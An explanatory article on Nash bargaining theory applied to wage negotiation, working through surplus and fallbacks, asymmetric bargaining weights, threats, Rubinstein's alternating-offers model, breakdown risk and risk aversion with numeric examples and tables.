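# Unequal bargaining power in wage negotiation and how it moves the Nash outcome away from an equal split

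## What does a wage negotiation divide, and what is the symmetric split?

In wage bargaining, an employer and a worker, or a union acting for many workers, settle on pay when both would rather have a deal than none. Economists treat this as a problem of division, because the job is worth more to the two sides together than what they could get apart, and the wage determines how much of the difference each side keeps. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out a rule for that division which is still standard in economic models of hiring. Under this rule, both sides gain the same amount when they are alike in every respect that matters to the theory. Employers and workers seldom are, so much of the rule's interest lies in how the wage changes when they differ.

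### Why there is something to divide

A worker and an employer have something to negotiate over because hiring is slow. While the employer advertises and interviews, work piles up, and the worker goes without pay or stays in a worse job. Once they have found each other, parting would put both through this again. In a perfectly competitive labour market, there would be nothing to negotiate over, because the worker could find an identical job immediately and the employer could fill the post just as fast, so neither would lose anything by parting.

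Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides shared the 2010 Nobel prize in economics for building this friction into the theory of labour markets. A VoxEU article on their work says the friction attaches a "rent" to existing jobs, meaning that if something outside their control separates an employer and a worker, at least one and often both end up worse off. The scientific background to the Nobel Prize (2010) says their model explains, among other things, how the benefits of a match are divided between the worker's wage and the firm's profit.

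Firm-specific training adds to the rent because it raises what the worker and employer can produce together without raising what the worker could earn elsewhere. For example, an employer who has spent two months teaching a technician the quirks of its own machines would have to spend two more teaching a replacement, while the technician's knowledge of those machines is worth nothing to another firm.

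A side's fallback is what it would get without a deal. The surplus is what the job is worth to both sides together, minus their combined fallbacks. Suppose a job yields 1,000 a week before the employer pays the wage. Without a deal, the worker would have 400 a week and the employer, with the post empty, would have nothing. The surplus is therefore 1,000 minus 400, or 600 a week.

Any wage between 400 and 1,000 leaves both the worker and the employer better off than no deal. Below 400 the worker does better elsewhere, and above 1,000 the employer loses money on the job. Usher (2010), in *Three Papers on Bargaining*, applies the same reasoning to an engineer and an ophthalmologist considering a joint venture, which makes sense only if its income exceeds the sum of what the two would earn separately. Likewise, if the worker could get 700 elsewhere and the employer could make 350 by renting out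 the workspace, no wage would suit them both, and they should part.

### What economists made of the range before Nash

The two ends of the range are easy to find, but between them every pound the worker gains is a pound the employer loses. Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, illustrated the problem with Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday, exchanging wages for labour. At one limit Friday would be just as well off working by himself, and at the other Crusoe would be just as well off without him. Edgeworth found nothing in either man's self-interest that picks out a point in between, and called the choice arbitrary unless someone arbitrates. He concluded more generally that "Contract without competition is indeterminate." He expected this to cause deadlock and a good deal of dissembling, since each side gains by hiding how much it would concede.

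Edgeworth showed that competition can settle the bargain. The range narrows as more Crusoes and Fridays enter the market, until with very many of them only one bargain remains. This result is of limited help with wages, because the search costs and special skills that create the surplus also keep rivals from competing it away.

According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), economists long tended to agree that the outcome would depend on "bargaining ability", which nobody had clearly defined. Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, attributed it to psychological traits outside their model.

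In 1928 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen published what Sapsford, in the survey *The Theory of Bargaining*, identifies as the first bargaining theory to predict a single outcome. Zeuthen framed it as a negotiation between a union and an employer. Each side compares accepting the other's current offer with holding out for its own demand and risking a conflict that would leave both with only their fallbacks. Zeuthen used this comparison to work out the highest risk of conflict each side would accept. The side with the lower maximum then makes a concession.

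Suppose that in the example the worker demands 900 and the employer offers 600. The worker would gain 500 from the demand and 200 from the offer, so holding out is worthwhile as long as the risk of conflict is below (500 − 200)/500, or 60%. The employer would gain 400 at its own offer and 100 at the worker's demand, so it would accept a risk of up to 75%. The worker's limit is lower, so the worker concedes, perhaps to 780. Now the worker's limit is about 47% and the employer's is 45%, so the employer has to move. The concessions continue this way until the two meet at 700.

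Sapsford collects several objections to Zeuthen's model. It isn't obvious that the side less willing to risk a conflict must yield. Each side also calculates at every step as though the other might capitulate completely, even though it only ever sees partial concessions, so the bargainers never learn. Zeuthen also did not explain where their estimates of the risk come from.

### Nash's problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, named negotiation between employer and labour union as one case of his problem. He left out the haggling and described each case only by its feasible set and its threat point. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs the two sides could reach by agreement. The threat point, which many authors call the disagreement point, is the pair of payoffs they get if they do not agree. In the example, it is 400 for the worker and 0 for the employer. Kıbrıs (2008),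 in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that either side can bring about the threat point alone, while an agreement needs both sides' consent.

The payoffs are utilities, numbers that measure how much a person prefers one outcome to another, including outcomes that depend on chance. When each extra pound is worth as much to a person as the last, utility is linear in money, so one can measure payoffs in pounds.

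Nash then asked what any reasonable solution should satisfy. In plain words, and with the names that later writers use, his conditions (or axioms) are these:

1. The two sides do not settle on a deal if another deal would make both better off (efficiency, or Pareto optimality).
2. If the situation looks exactly the same from both sides, both gain the same (symmetry).
3. The units in which someone measures a side's utility make no difference to the deal (scale invariance). Kıbrıs illustrates this with a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. Doubling all the EU's payoff numbers leaves the agreed tariff where it was, at one half.
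4. If some possible deals drop out, but the one the parties would have chosen is still available, they still choose it (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Nash numbered only three of these as conditions on the solution, because he had already built the freedom of scale into his account of utility. He proved that only one rule meets all four: choose the agreement at which the product of the two sides' gains over the threat point is largest. For a wage w, that means maximising

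(w − 400) × (1,000 − w).

| Wage | Worker's gain | Employer's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 600 | 200 | 400 | 80,000 |
| 700 | 300 | 300 | 90,000 |
| 800 | 400 | 200 | 80,000 |
| 900 | 500 | 100 | 50,000 |

Setting the derivative, 1,400 − 2w, to zero confirms that the best wage is 700. Zeuthen's concessions ended at the same figure. Bishop (1964) reports in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* that the economist John Harsanyi restated Zeuthen's theory in terms of utility and showed that it always leads to Nash's outcome.

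Nash's proof shows why the solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Nash chooses the units of utility so that the agreement with the largest product gives each side a gain of exactly 1. No other feasible agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the two sides could agree on a lottery that gave it a small chance and the first agreement the remaining chance. The product of their expected gains would then exceed 1, which contradicts the assumption that 1 is the largest feasible product. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose outer edge is the line where gains sum to 2. In that larger set, only the point (1, 1) satisfies both efficiency and symmetry. By the fourth condition, removing the extra deals doesn't change the solution, so (1, 1) is also the solution for the original set.

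Maximizing the product of the two sides' utility gains also gives an answer where "half each" would have no meaning. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter items such as a book, a whip, a pen and a knife. The swap with the largest product raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5. These numbers don't show that Bill did better, because the two utility scales have no common unit.

The last of the four conditions has drawn the most doubt. Suppose a law caps the wage at 800. A wage of 700 is still legal, so Nash's rule still gives 700. But the cap removes the worker's best outcomes and none of the employer's, and a negotiator might well expect that to matter. Kıbrıs traces a rival rule, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, to this controversy. Their rule sets each side's gain in proportion to the most it could gain. With the cap, those maximum gains are 400 for the worker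 and 600 for the employer, so the wage is 640. Without the cap, both rules give 700.

### Where the equality comes from

The wage example needs only two of Nash's conditions, symmetry and efficiency. Both sides measure their gains in pounds, so the possible gains form a triangle that stays the same if the two sides are swapped. Symmetry then requires equal gains and efficiency requires that they add up to £600, so each side gains £300. Symmetry alone would also allow gains of £200 each, which would waste £200, so Usher slightly overstates the case in holding that symmetry mandates the fifty-fifty split by itself. Usher is still right on the main point, that Nash extended the idea of an equal division from money to utility and did not derive the equality from a more basic principle.

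Nash assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, that each fully knows the other's tastes, and that they are "equal in bargaining skill". He took the symmetry condition to express that equal skill. In *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1959) argued that symmetry does not follow from the assumption that rational people hold rational expectations about each other. If he is right, two perfectly rational bargainers could settle at 650 or at 800 without either having made a mistake.

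Scholars still disagree about what sort of claim the symmetric split is. Usher treats it as a shared sense of fairness, reinforced because an even split is the one rule everybody can recognise. Binmore and colleagues treat Nash's solution as a prediction about rational players and set questions of justice aside. Nash's text gives some support to both, since he wrote of rational expectations of gain and of "fair bargains" on the same page. For wages, it is probably more useful to read 700 as the wage to expect when the two sides have no reason to fare differently apart from their fallbacks. The effect of any other reason can then be measured from that baseline.

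The symmetric split gives the worker and the employer equal gains over their fallbacks. At a wage of 700, the worker receives 700 and the employer keeps 300, but each is 300 better off than without the deal. Dividing the whole 1,000 evenly would give the worker a gain of only 100 and the employer a gain of 500. The share of a firm's revenue that goes to wages therefore cannot show, on its own, who bargained well. Judging that also requires knowing the fallbacks, which outsiders can rarely observe directly.

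The wage can move away from 700 in three ways, even if the job still yields 1,000 a week. First, a fallback may change, which moves the threat point and so the wage at which both sides gain equally (though it matters whether a side gets that fallback by leaving for good or while holding out). Second, the two sides may have different bargaining weights. Kıbrıs notes that if we drop symmetry but keep Nash's other conditions, the remaining rules are those that raise each side's gain to its own power before multiplying. Third, the two sides may differ in how they bear risk and delay, as a worker with rent due on Friday and a company with a year's cash in the bank plausibly do.

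## How does a change in either side's fallback move the wage?

Under Nash's rule, a better fallback raises a worker's wage, but usually by less than the fallback improved, because it also shrinks the surplus and the worker bears a share of that loss. If the job yields p, the wage is w, and the fallbacks of the worker and the firm are d_w and d_f, then the worker gains w − d_w from a deal and the firm gains p − w − d_f.

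The asymmetric Nash solution, which allows for unequal bargaining weights, raises the worker's gain to a power β between 0 and 1 and the employer's to the power 1 − β before multiplying them. The agreed wage is the one that maximises

(w − d_w)^β × (p − w − d_f)^(1−β).

The number β is the worker's bargaining weight, and β = ½ brings back the symmetric split. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

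β / (w − d_w) = (1 − β) / (p − w − d_f).

The two gains therefore stand in the ratio β to 1 − β. Together they make up the whole surplus, p − d_w − d_f, so the worker's gain is the fraction β of it, and

w = d_w + β(p − d_w − d_f).

If the worker's fallback rises by a pound, the first term rises by a pound, but the surplus shrinks by a pound, so the worker's share of it falls by β of a pound. The wage therefore rises by 1 − β of a pound. If the employer's fallback rises by a pound, the surplus shrinks by the same amount but the first term doesn't change, so the wage falls by β of a pound. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2018), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, leave out the employer's fallback and write the formula as a weighted average, β times the job's productivity plus (1 − β) times the worker's fallback.

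The table applies the formula to the job that yields 1,000 a week, once with equal weights and once with the worker's weight at 0.1.

| Fallbacks | Surplus | Wage at β = ½ | Wage at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 400, employer 0 | 600 | 700 | 460 |
| Worker 500, employer 0 | 500 | 750 | 550 |
| Worker 200, employer 0 | 800 | 600 | 280 |
| Worker 400, employer 200 | 400 | 600 | 440 |

In the last row the employer has found a replacement who would leave it 200 a week after wages. With equal weights, this lowers the worker's wage by 100, to 600, as much as if her own fallback had dropped from 400 to 200. But losing the job would hurt her half as much as in that case, because 600 is only 200 more than her fallback of 400, while it is 400 more than a fallback of 200.

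At equal weights the formula reduces to w = ½(p + d_w − d_f), so the fallbacks affect the wage only through the gap between them. If the worker's fallback rises to 550 and the employer's to 150, the surplus drops from 600 to 300 but the wage stays at 700. With other weights, the wage stays the same when the two fallbacks rise in the ratio β to 1 − β, because the threat point then moves straight towards the agreement. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* uses this property as the main condition in a new derivation of Nash's rule that does not rely on the disputed independence of irrelevant alternatives.

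### Why a small weight makes the fallback matter more

A better fallback raises a worker's wage more when she has less bargaining power. The last column of the table shows that each extra pound of fallback adds 90p to the wage at β = 0.1, against 50p at equal weights. At β = 0.1 she gets only a tenth of the surplus, so her wage is mostly fallback. If her fallback falls by a pound, the surplus grows by a pound, but she gets only 10p of it. A worker with β = 1 would take the whole surplus whatever her alternatives, and only the employer's fallback would limit her wage.

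The same weight determines how much productivity raises the wage, since an extra pound of p adds β pounds to w. Wages that barely respond to productivity should therefore respond strongly to fallbacks. Jäger and colleagues argue that existing estimates of how wages follow firms' productivity imply a weight of around 0.1, so fallbacks should largely determine most workers' wages. But when Austria raised its unemployment benefits, they found almost no response in wages.

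### When the fallback is another wage

The example treats the 400 as a fixed sum. For most workers the fallback is a spell of looking for work and then another job, at a wage they will also have to bargain over. L’Haridon, Malherbet and Pérez-Duarte (2010), in *Does Bargaining Matter in the Small Firm Matching Model?*, set out how the standard model of a labour market with search costs handles this. Firms go on opening posts until an empty one is worth nothing to its owner, which puts the employer's fallback at zero. With equal weights, the worker's fallback is

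z + γθ,

where z is what a person has while unemployed, including benefits, γ is the cost of keeping a post open, and θ is the number of vacancies per unemployed person. More vacancies per jobseeker shorten the search and so raise the fallback, and the wage goes up by half as much.

A change in every worker's fallback moves wages by more than the formula gives for a single bargain, because each worker's fallback depends partly on what other workers earn. Suppose that all workers have a bargaining weight of ½ and that every extra 100 in wages elsewhere adds 50 to a worker's fallback. If a higher benefit adds 100 to everyone's fallback, wages first rise by 50. That rise adds 25 to each fallback, which adds another 12.5 to each wage. Each further increase is a quarter the size of the one before, so wages rise by about 67 in total. If a better outside offer raised just one worker's fallback by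 100, that worker's wage would rise by 50.

Beaudry, Green and Sand (2012), in *Does Industrial Composition Matter for Wages?*, built this feedback into a model of cities with many industries. In their model, an unemployed worker sometimes finds a new job in their old industry and sometimes gets one at random from all the vacancies in the city. A shop assistant therefore has a better fallback in a city with well-paid steel jobs, so the shop has to pay more even if its own sales haven't changed.

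Beaudry and colleagues give the example of a city that loses an industry employing 10% of its workforce at a wage premium of 20%, roughly what happened to Pittsburgh when its steel industry collapsed in the 1980s. The average wage falls by 2% (10% of 20%) if we count only the people who have to change industry. With the feedback, Beaudry and colleagues estimate a fall of 6–7%. They assume that people look for work only while unemployed, which they call an important limitation. In practice, an employed worker can also bargain with a rival offer, which may be a much better fallback than unemployment.

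Jarosch, Nimczik and Sorkin (2021) argue in *Granular Search, Market Structure, and Wages* that a worker's fallback is worse when the employer is large, because some of the other vacancies the worker might try for belong to the same firm, and a firm does not compete against its own vacancies. A nurse in a town where one company runs most of the clinics has fewer real alternatives than there are advertised posts.

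### Choosing a threat before bargaining

So far we have treated both sides' fallbacks as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his 1950 theory to cases in which the two sides choose them. Each side first commits to a threat, meaning what it will do if there is no agreement. The two threats together determine the threat point, and the sides then bargain from there as in the earlier theory.

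Suppose the worker in the example is a technician with two possible threats. One is to leave for the best-paid job elsewhere, at 400. The other is to join the employer's closest rival for 350, which would cost the employer 200 a week in lost customers. The employer can either let the technician go quietly or contest the departure in court, at a cost of 20 a week to itself and 100 to the technician. With equal weights, the agreed wage depends on the threats as follows:

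| Technician's threat | Employer would not sue | Employer would sue |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best-paid job | 700 | 660 |
| Join the rival | 775 | 735 |

The technician's threat to join the rival raises the wage by 75 whatever the employer does, and the employer's threat to sue lowers it by 40 whatever the technician does. So both make the harsher threat and agree on 735. If the talks broke down, the technician would be left with 250 and the employer would lose 220, when they could have had 400 and 0. They avoid these losses by reaching a deal.

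This is how a side can gain from a threat that it would lose by carrying out. In general, a threat that would cost the worker a and the employer b changes the wage by βb − (1 − β)a. With equal weights, a threat raises the wage if it would cost the employer more than the worker. If the worker's weight is 0.1, the technician's threat to join the rival would lower her wage by 25, because each pound of her own loss of 50 counts nine times as much as each pound of the employer's loss of 200. At that weight, the employer's threat to sue lowers the wage by 88 instead of 40. A small weight therefore makes a worker's costly threats less effective and the employer's threats more effective.

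Both sides benefit from the bargain as a whole, but in the choice of threats, whatever one side gains the other loses. Harsanyi noted in a seminar published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi et al., 1994) that the best threats therefore have maximin and minimax properties. Each side picks the threat that guarantees it the best result against the other's most damaging reply.

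These threats change the wage only if the two sides are committed to carrying them out. Once talks have failed, the technician would rather earn 400 than 350, and the employer would rather avoid its legal costs. If each side expects the other to back down at that point, neither threat is credible and the wage returns to 700. Nash avoided this problem by assumption, since his theory covers what Harsanyi described as games in which players can make irrevocable threats. Binmore and colleagues, following Schelling, doubt that people can often bind themselves in this way. They write that an opponent can dismiss a threat as "mere bombast" unless carrying it out would be in the threatener's own interest.

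Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, applied Nash's reasoning to two parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. They concluded that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off setting. Their result fits an employer and a union who negotiate every year, with a strike as the obvious threat, better than it fits a technician who will leave once. Schelling's doubt seems right for the technician, unless something outside the talks, such as a contract already signed with the rival, makes the threat hard to take back.

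### Is the direction special to Nash's rule?

A better fallback might affect the wage differently under other rules for dividing a surplus. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, for example, gives each side a gain in proportion to the most it could gain. The equal-gains rule, also called the egalitarian solution, gives both sides the same increase in utility over their fallbacks.

When the two sides divide money pound for pound, these rules and the symmetric Nash rule all lead to the same wage. L'Haridon and colleagues prove this for the standard search model. In the example, either side could gain at most the whole 600, so giving each the same proportion of its maximum also gives them equal gains of 300. Bayindir-Upmann and Gerber (2003), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution in Labor-Market Negotiations*, point to a more general result. If the best available deals form a straight line in utility terms,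 every rule that is efficient, symmetric and unaffected by the units of utility picks the same point on it.

The rules give different results when something bends or cuts that line. Under the earlier legal cap of 800, a rise in the worker's fallback from 400 to 500 raises the Nash wage by 50, from 700 to 750, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky wage by 47.5, from 640 to 687.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky wage also lacks the stability described earlier. If the threat point moves halfway towards the agreement at 640, the wage rises to about 665, whereas moving it halfway towards the Nash agreement would leave the Nash wage unchanged.

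A worker to whom each extra pound matters less than the last bends the line instead of cutting it. Suppose the worker's utility is the square root of income and there is no cap. The three rules then give these wages:

| Rule | Worker's fallback 400 | Worker's fallback 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 681 | 738 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 683 | 739 |
| Equal gains | 651 | 719 |

The equal-gains figures depend on how one compares the worker's utility with the employer's. The table follows L'Haridon and colleagues, who choose the scale on which an extra pound is worth the same to both when the wage equals the whole output. With plain square roots, the first equal-gains wage would be 989 instead of 651, which is a good reason to be cautious with that rule. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky wages are close in this example, and L'Haridon and colleagues found that they stay close for plausible values of their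 model's parameters, even when workers strongly dislike risk.

Every wage in the table rises with the worker's fallback, and theorists have proved that this holds much more widely. Thomson, in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987), studied what happens when one side's fallback payoff rises while the other fallback payoffs and the set of possible agreements stay the same. Under the best-known rules, the side whose fallback improved gets a higher payoff. According to Bossert, the rules Thomson covered include the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules.

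Under Nash's rule, a higher fallback for the worker makes the worker's gain smaller at every wage. One more pound is then a larger proportional increase in that gain, so the product of the two gains peaks at a higher wage.

Thomson also considered a stronger requirement, that nobody else should gain when one party's fallback improves, and found that the rules do not always meet it. They always do when one worker and one employer reach a bargain that wastes nothing, because any gain for the worker is a loss for the employer. With three parties, say two unions and an employer, a better fallback for one union could also help the other.

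Bayindir-Upmann and Gerber studied a union and an employers' federation that bargain over both pay and the number of jobs. A higher fallback for workers raises the wage under all three rules in their model too, although its effect on employment can differ between rules. They found an exception under a fourth rule, which makes both sides fall short of their best possible outcomes by the same amount. A higher fallback for workers changes both best outcomes, so the wage can move either way. Few wage models use this rule, but the exception means that logic alone does not guarantee that a higher fallback for workers raises the wage.

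In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics raise a different objection, about the size of the effect. They object that in standard theory, power determines what each side would get in a conflict but not how they divide the surplus. In their example, two siblings must split ten euros. A legal fight would leave one with two euros and the other with one, and waste the remaining seven. Nash's rule, like the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, divides the seven equally, so the siblings get 5.5 and 4.5. But they argue that the siblings could first secure the amounts they would get from the fight, then fight only over the seven, where the stronger would again get twice as much as the weaker. Repeating the argument until nothing remains in dispute gives 6.67 and 3.33.

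They count industrial disputes among the cases their argument fits, because the parties still have to deal with each other after talks fail. The argument does not cover a buyer in a bazaar who walks to the next shop or, by the same reasoning, a worker who would leave for another job. Their solution matches an asymmetric Nash solution when conflict always leaves the two sides with amounts in the same ratio. The bargaining weights then have that ratio, so the siblings' weights are two thirds and one third.

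## What is a bargaining weight, and what makes one side's larger?

Without symmetry, Nash's other three conditions do not determine the worker's bargaining weight β, which sets her share of the surplus. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, credit John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with proposing the resulting family of asymmetric Nash solutions in 1972, and Ehud Kalai with a much simpler derivation in 1977.

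### How one number settles every bargain

Suppose a worker and an employer would split a surplus of £1 into 25p for her and 75p for the employer. A surplus of £600 is the same problem in larger units, so by scale invariance she would again get a quarter, or £150.

The set of possible gains may instead have a curved edge, because one side values each extra pound less than the last. Nash's proof for equal weights carries over if we draw a straight line that touches the edge where (worker's gain)^¼ × (employer's gain)^¾ is largest. In the triangle below the line, that point gives the worker a quarter of the most she could gain and the employer three quarters of the most it could gain. The point is therefore the solution for the triangle and, as before, for the smaller set inside it.

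So if we saw these two divide a single pound, we would know β for every other bargain between them. But the three conditions don't determine how they would divide it. Anbarci and Sun point out that the derivations of 1972 and 1977 describe the whole family without singling out any member. They single one out by adding the condition that each side must do at least as well as in a lottery over who dictates the terms, which the worker wins with probability β. In the running example, with β = ¼, the lottery gives the worker a one-in-four chance of naming a wage of 1,000 and a three-in-four chance of having to take 400, which averages 550.

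Kalai also showed that unequal weights can arise among people who are all alike. His construction makes copies of the bargainers and applies Nash's symmetric rule to the enlarged group. Suppose three partners own a restaurant, share its profit equally and must all sign the cook's contract. Four people now have to agree, so Nash's rule maximises the product of four gains. Each partner gains a third of 1,000 − w, and constant factors make no difference to where the maximum lies, so the wage is the one that maximises

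(w − 400) × (1,000 − w)³.

That wage is 550, at which the cook and each partner gain 150. A single owner would have paid 700. The owners' gain enters the product three times and the cook's once, which gives the same wage as bargaining between one worker and one owner at β = ¼. With m copies of the worker and n of the employer, the worker's weight is m/(m + n), which can be brought as close as one likes to any value between 0 and 1 by making the groups large enough. I doubt that many firms pay lower wages for this reason, since partners usually agree on a position and then bargain as one.

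### Patience

When one worker bargains with one employer, unequal weights must come from some other source. Theorists have most studied what each side loses by waiting. The economist John Cross observed in 1969 that if neither side lost anything by waiting, neither would ever have a reason to settle today.

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which only impatience pushes the two sides to agree. Suppose the job in the example starts as soon as they settle, and until then the worker receives her 400 and the post stays empty. She proposes a wage, and the employer accepts or refuses. If it refuses, some time passes before it proposes a wage, which she can accept or refuse. They can keep alternating offers forever, and neither side has to stand by an earlier offer.

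Rubinstein counted only subgame-perfect equilibria, which are outcomes that rest on credible threats. Without that restriction, any wage in the range could result, because an employer convinced that the worker would never take less than 900 would pay 900.

Let δ_w be the fraction of a gain's value that survives one round of waiting for the worker, and δ_f the same for the employer. Call the worker's share of the surplus x when she makes the offer and y when the employer does. Two conditions then determine both shares:

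1. The employer offers her just enough to make waiting pointless, so y = δ_w x.
2. She leaves the employer just what it could get by waiting, so 1 − x = δ_f (1 − y).

Putting the first into the second gives

x = (1 − δ_f) / (1 − δ_w δ_f).

Suppose the worker discounts the future at 12% a year and the employer at 4%, and offers are a year apart. Then δ_w is about 0.887 and δ_f about 0.961. The worker gets 26.5% of the surplus if she makes the first offer and 23.5% if the employer does. In both cases the other side accepts at once. The table shows how the wage changes as offers come faster.

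| Time between offers | Wage if the worker offers first | Wage if the employer offers first |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 559 | 541 |
| Three months | 552 | 548 |
| One month | 551 | 549 |
| Close to zero | 550 | 550 |

The advantage of going first disappears, but the advantage of patience doesn't. In the limit, the worker's share is

ρ_f / (ρ_w + ρ_f),

where ρ_w and ρ_f are the two discount rates. Here that is 4/16, or a quarter, which makes the wage 550. At that wage, waiting costs both sides the same, since 12% of her gain of 150 and 4% of the employer's gain of 450 both come to 18. At a higher wage she would have more to lose from delay than the employer, and at a lower wage less.

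Binmore and colleagues describe this limit as an asymmetric Nash solution in which each side's power is the inverse of its discount rate. The split therefore depends only on the ratio of the rates. The worker would also get a quarter if her rate were 0.12% and the employer's 0.04%, so she remains at a disadvantage even when delay matters very little to either side. Likewise, the employer gains nothing if both rates rise in the same proportion.

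Rubinstein also proved that no other outcome is possible. Avner Shaked and John Sutton later found a short proof. Let M be the largest share the worker gets in any equilibrium when she makes the offer. When the employer makes the offer, it never needs to give her more than δ_w M, so it can keep at least 1 − δ_w M. It will therefore refuse any offer from her that leaves it less than δ_f (1 − δ_w M), so M is at most 1 − δ_f (1 − δ_w M). Solving for M shows that it is at most the x above. The same reasoning, applied to the smallest share she could get, shows that this share is at least x.

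The proof requires money to be finely divisible. Binmore and colleagues consider a dollar that can be divided only into whole cents, when each round of delay reduces its value by less than 1%. Any division can then be an equilibrium, because the smallest possible reward for not waiting, one cent, is too large. They judge that in practice people usually notice small sums more readily than such small delays. The proof also requires that there be only two parties. Shaked found that with three, every division can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough, so the theory is much less useful when, for example, two unions and an employer must all agree.

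### When each round costs a fixed sum

With discounting, each side loses a percentage of its potential gain when agreement is delayed. Rubinstein also considered bargainers who lose a fixed amount in every round. Suppose a worker and an employer are dividing a one-off sum of 600, and each refused offer costs the worker 11 and the employer 10. The worker gets 10 if she makes the first offer and nothing if the employer does. If we swap the costs, she gets all 600 if she makes the first offer and 590 if the employer does.

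To see why, suppose she expected to get 300 from her own next offer. Waiting for it would cost her 11, so the employer could offer her 289 now and keep 311. One round earlier, she would have to offer the employer 301, because waiting for its 311 would cost it 10, and she would keep 299. Her expected share therefore drops by 1 each time we step back to her previous offer, until it is too small to be worth waiting for. Her fixed cost of waiting stays at 11 however small her share becomes, whereas with discounting her loss from waiting shrinks along with her share, so the fall stops at a quarter.

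If the two costs are equal, many divisions can be equilibria. When the costs are also no more than a third of the sum at stake, some of these equilibria involve refused offers and wasted time, even though both sides know everything about each other.

The all-or-nothing result is hard to take literally, since a difference of 1 in costs determines who gets almost 600. But some of a worker's costs of delay are fixed, such as her rent, which is the same whatever wage she is holding out for. Skillman (2020), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Labor Market Analysis*, likewise finds that fixed and percentage costs have different strategic effects when bargaining takes place inside a labour market. How much a costly delay weakens a worker's position therefore depends on the form of the cost as well as its size.

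### The risk that talks collapse

Negotiations can also end before either side wants them to. The company may freeze its budget, or the manager who wanted to hire may leave. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) analysed two versions of the alternating-offers game in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*. In one, the bargainers settle because they are impatient, and in the other, because each refusal might end the talks. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, both versions lead to a Nash solution, but with different utilities and threat points.

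When both pressures are present, each side's weight is proportional to 1/(λ + ρ), where λ is the yearly rate at which outside events end the talks. The reason is the same as before. A moment's delay puts a side's whole gain at risk at rate λ and reduces its value at rate ρ, and the two sides settle where delay costs them equally. The worker's weight is therefore

β = (λ + ρ_f) / (2λ + ρ_w + ρ_f).

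The next table is based on the same discount rates, 12% and 4%, and on the assumption that a breakdown leaves the worker with her 400 and the employer with an empty post, as they are during the talks. If a breakdown would leave them in a different position, the threat point moves too.

| Breakdown rate λ | β | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 550 |
| 4% a year | 0.33 | 600 |
| 12% a year | 0.40 | 640 |
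| Once a year on average | 0.48 | 689 |
| Once a month on average | 0.498 | 699 |

Impatience makes the weights unequal when the two sides have different discount rates. A breakdown happens to both sides at once, so the risk of one pushes the weights towards equality, but only if they agree on how likely it is. If impatience played no part, but the worker thought a breakdown three times as likely as the employer did and both knew this, the same algebra would give her a bargaining weight of a quarter.

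For an ordinary job offer, the last row of the table is probably the most realistic. Employers seldom keep an offer open for a year, and the difference between 12% and 4% a year hardly matters compared with a monthly risk of losing the deal. Even a worker who discounted the future at 400% a year, perhaps because she could borrow only from a payday lender, would have a weight of 0.43 and earn 658. So impatience alone could produce a weight as low as 0.1 only if the worker were desperate or the talks were very unlikely to break down. A union and an employer who are certain to keep dealing with each other come closer to the first row.

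The rules of the talks can also make the weights unequal. Anbarci and Sun review several models in which chance decides, in each round, who makes the next offer. As the risk of breakdown goes to zero, each side's weight approaches its probability of being chosen. A worker who makes one offer in four therefore has β = ¼, even if both sides are equally patient. An employer that always makes the offers takes the whole surplus, so β = 0, as when a job is advertised at a fixed, take-it-or-leave-it wage.

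### Risk aversion, savings and need

In 1981 Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved that under Nash's rule, a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse opponent. Suppose the employer values every pound equally, while the worker's utility is the square root of her gain over the fallback. If g is her gain, the symmetric rule maximises

√g × (600 − g).

The maximum is at g = 200, so the wage is 600 instead of 700. In pounds, she gets a third of the surplus, just as she would with linear utility and β = ⅓.

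Her attitude to risk matters even though the agreed wage is certain, because holding out for more is a gamble. At a wage of 700, the employer would accept about a 1 in 300 risk of breakdown to save one more pound, but she would accept only about 1 in 600 to gain one. By Zeuthen's reasoning, she therefore gives way until the wage falls to 600, where both would accept a risk of 1 in 400.

Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different game. Each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness brings a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. In the simplest example, two identical players split the surplus equally, but talks break down half the time. Other versions of the game can make breakdowns as rare as one likes. The split is equal because a player with the larger share would lose more from a breakdown, and so has less reason to be tough.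 If one player is more risk-averse, that player gets less.

A utility equal to the square root of the gain describes a worker in serious need, because it makes the first few pounds above her fallback extremely valuable. In the previous section, a worker whose utility was the square root of her whole income earned 681, only 19 less than under linear utility. We can connect the two cases by taking the square root of what she has left after fixed commitments such as rent. Her fallback is 400 in every case.

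| Worker's circumstances | Wage |
|---|---|
| Other income of 1,000 a week | 693 |
| No other income and no commitments | 681 |
| Commitments of 380 a week | 634 |
| Commitments of 400 a week | 600 |

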